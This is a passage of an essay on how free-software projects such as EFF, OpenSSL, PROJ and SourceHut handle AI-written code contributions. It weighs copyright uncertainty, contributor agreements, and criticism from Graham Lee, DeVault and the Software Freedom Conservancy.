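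If the court accepts the government's view and applies the same reasoning to code, a volunteer who asks an agent for ten versions of the retry function and submits the best one wouldn't own the copyright to it. If the volunteer then reorganized the function by hand, they might own the copyright to those changes.

The position in the European Union is similar. FSFE cites a 2024 survey in which member states agreed that work generated entirely by an LLM can't have copyright, but that partly generated work can if the human contribution was significant. FSFE treats the United Kingdom and Ireland as outliers.

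Guadamuz (2026), in *AI has no copyright?*, argues that the matter is less settled than most people think. The well-known refusals of copyright all come from the US and concern images. He adds that even if AI writes only a quarter of new code, a strict rule against copyright in AI output would leave a large part of a very profitable industry unprotected. He thinks the law may have to change, or may already have the tools to deal with this. The size of the problem makes it more likely that courts and lawmakers will look for a way around a strict rule, though it doesn't prove him right about the law.

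Companies are already preparing for the uncertainty by recording what their engineers contribute and relying more on trade secrets, according to Law360's *'Vibe Coding' Pushes Cos. To Rethink Copyright Protection*. EFF publishes all its code, so it can't rely on trade secrets. Its disclosure rule could give it some record of who wrote what, but only if contributors write more than "AI-assisted".

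### Contributor agreements after AI

The legal problem is more immediate for projects that ask contributors to sign a license agreement, a contract that gives the project the right to use their work. OpenSSL, whose encryption library much of the internet uses, found that its agreement no longer matched the contributions it was receiving. The agreement was written for contributors who were the authors of their code, could license the copyright, and could truthfully promise that the code was original. OpenSSL explains that a person can't license a copyright that doesn't exist.

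OpenSSL handled the copyright question by updating its contributor agreement instead of banning AI. Anyone who uses AI for a non-trivial part of a contribution must sign the updated agreement and note the AI use in the commit message. Contributors don't claim to own any AI-generated part that has no copyright, and the OpenSSL Foundation accepts it on that basis. Missing copyright is therefore manageable, at least for a project that mainly wants permission to use the code, but it is a harder problem for one that wants to enforce copyleft.

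An LLM may also reproduce somebody else's code from its training data, which could make the project infringe that person's copyright. OpenSSL asks contributors to state that, to the best of their knowledge, this hasn't happened. PROJ likewise holds contributors responsible and lets a reviewer ask where a piece of code came from. Such promises have limited value, because a volunteer can't easily tell whether a retry function resembles one of the millions that a model has processed. EFF's AI rules don't address either problem.

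Software Freedom Conservancy's *Recommendations When Using LLM-backed Generative AI Systems for FOSS Contributions* advises against hasty conclusions about any of this. It notes that people seldom start with a prompt alone. Usually they ask an agent to change an existing program, and if that program is under a copyleft license, they must license the change the same way.

This can be consistent with FSFE's view that nobody can put terms on code without copyright. A change to an existing function usually includes or depends on code that people wrote, so anyone who distributes the result needs permission for that older code. This reasoning doesn't apply to an entirely new function that somebody copies out of the program. Until courts decide, the Conservancy considers copyleft the safest choice. It also recommends that contributors save their prompts and notes, which would help if anyone later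 had to establish what a person had contributed.

### Legal authorship and EFF's "written by you"

EFF accepts AI-written code but requires people to write the comments and documentation. Copyright can't explain this rule, because a project worried about ownership would want people to write the code and would care much less about the comments.

A sentence can also satisfy one of the two ideas of authorship but not the other. The volunteer from Brazil who writes a long explanation in Portuguese keeps the copyright in it when an AI translates it, but EFF might not accept the English version as "written by you". Conversely, a volunteer who types "Wait for the backup to finish" has complied with EFF's rule, though a phrase that short almost certainly has no copyright.

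PROJ uses "author" in another sense when it calls the contributor "always the author". It means that the contributor is accountable for the work, which is similar to what Peyton Jones meant in the GHC debate. A project can assign this responsibility to anyone who agrees to take it, but it can't create a copyright by doing so.

### EFF's opposition to broader copyright

EFF has another reason not to rest its policy on copyright, because it generally wants copyright to cover less. When it dismissed extending copyright in February, it referred to its earlier arguments. In an article reprinted in Techdirt's *AI And Copyright* (2025), EFF argues that making developers license their training material would make valuable research too complicated and expensive. It also expects a licensing requirement to do little for working artists' incomes, since publishers have far more bargaining power.

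EFF has held to this position even when the complaints came from programmers. A group of anonymous GitHub contributors sued after OpenAI and Microsoft used code from the site to train LLMs. They alleged that the models produced code similar to theirs without their names and copyright notices, citing a US law against intentionally removing such information. EFF filed a brief opposing their interpretation of the law. An appeals court rejected that interpretation on 16 September, a decision Mullin (2026) welcomed in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*.

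These arguments are about what AI companies may do with other people's work, so they don't settle whether a volunteer owns a function that an agent wrote. They suggest that EFF may not be greatly troubled if nobody owns some of the code in its programs, but this is an inference, since EFF hasn't discussed the copyright status of contributions to its own projects.

### The objection that AI rules restrict software freedom

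In *Free Software and LLM Contribution Policies*, Graham Lee criticizes projects that ban AI or treat it with special suspicion. Lee finds it perverse to give people the freedom to improve a program and then tell them which tools they may use, and compares an AI ban to refusing a change because someone wrote it in a particular text editor. LLMs also let people with no programming background adapt software to their own needs, a freedom that used to mean very little to them in practice.

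Lee also worries that a strict project may split its community or lose it to a rival, because people whose changes are rejected can publish their own version. And if free software developers refuse to use AI while companies use it, he fears that companies will be able to make closed copies of free programs cheaply. He would rather projects set quality standards, enforce them with automatic checks, and apply them to everyone.

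EFF already agrees with part of Lee's criticism, since it opposes banning tools on principle. But the criticism still applies to EFF's policy of giving AI-written code lower priority, because that priority depends on the tool rather than the result. It also applies, less strongly, to the rule on comments.

But the freedom to improve a program doesn't include a right to have a change accepted. A volunteer whose pull request EFF never reviews can still run the repaired Certbot and share it with others. Lee's alternative also relies too heavily on automatic checks, which can't catch a false comment, so it would still take up maintainers' time.

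Lee isn't worried about code that has no copyright, because nobody can use copyright to stop people from using code that nobody owns. That is true of the published code, but a company could improve it and keep the improved version closed, which copyleft is meant to prevent.

In the comments on Lee's post, Matt Campbell, who started a library that helps programmers make software accessible to disabled people, says he sometimes uses LLMs, but not for free software. He wants as many programs as possible to use his library and thinks uncertain copyright could put some developers off. A project can therefore refuse AI-written code to make its software easier for others to reuse.

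### The objection to accepting any AI-written code

DeVault's first argument for SourceHut's restrictions is that companies build LLMs from huge amounts of free software, disregard the license terms, and charge people to use the result. He adds that the models are mostly closed and that the companies give little back. He also cites a dispute over chardet, a library that detects a file's text encoding, as an example of people using LLMs to rewrite a program and escape its copyleft terms. His largest concern is the climate. He considers LLMs a very inefficient way to write software and cites an estimate that planned AI infrastructure will need about as much electricity as India.

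DeVault acknowledges that LLMs find real bugs, including security flaws, and that this has made free software more robust. But he doesn't think the benefits of vibe coding outweigh the drawbacks.

EFF can't easily dismiss this criticism, since it expressed several of the same worries in February, but none of its conditions addresses them.

The best reply is that a ban at EFF would achieve very little, because a few small projects refusing AI-written patches would have no measurable effect on electricity use or on how companies train models. DeVault answers this kind of argument by saying that institutions should act where they have influence. That is more convincing for a hosting service that can set terms for many projects than for the three or four people who maintain Certbot.

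Lee points to another possible reply, which is that some models don't fit DeVault's description. Apertus, for example, was trained openly on open data, and people can run it themselves. A complete ban would exclude it along with closed models. EFF could in theory accept only code from open models, but it couldn't check which model a contributor had used.

The Software Freedom Conservancy takes a position between the two criticisms. It detests closed AI systems but accepts them as a "strategic compromise" when they can greatly speed up improvements to free software, and it notes that free software developers have used closed tools for nearly fifty years. Campbell objects that LLMs are a new kind of tool, because their output draws on everyone's work without respecting the licenses. A closed compiler from the 1980s turned a programmer's own code into a program without supplying code derived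 from other people's work.

The Conservancy's first recommendation is that the free software community should support people who reject LLMs, not merely tolerate them. EFF does this in a small way by giving priority to human-written code, so a volunteer who refuses to use AI won't have to wait behind people who submit more changes because an agent writes them.
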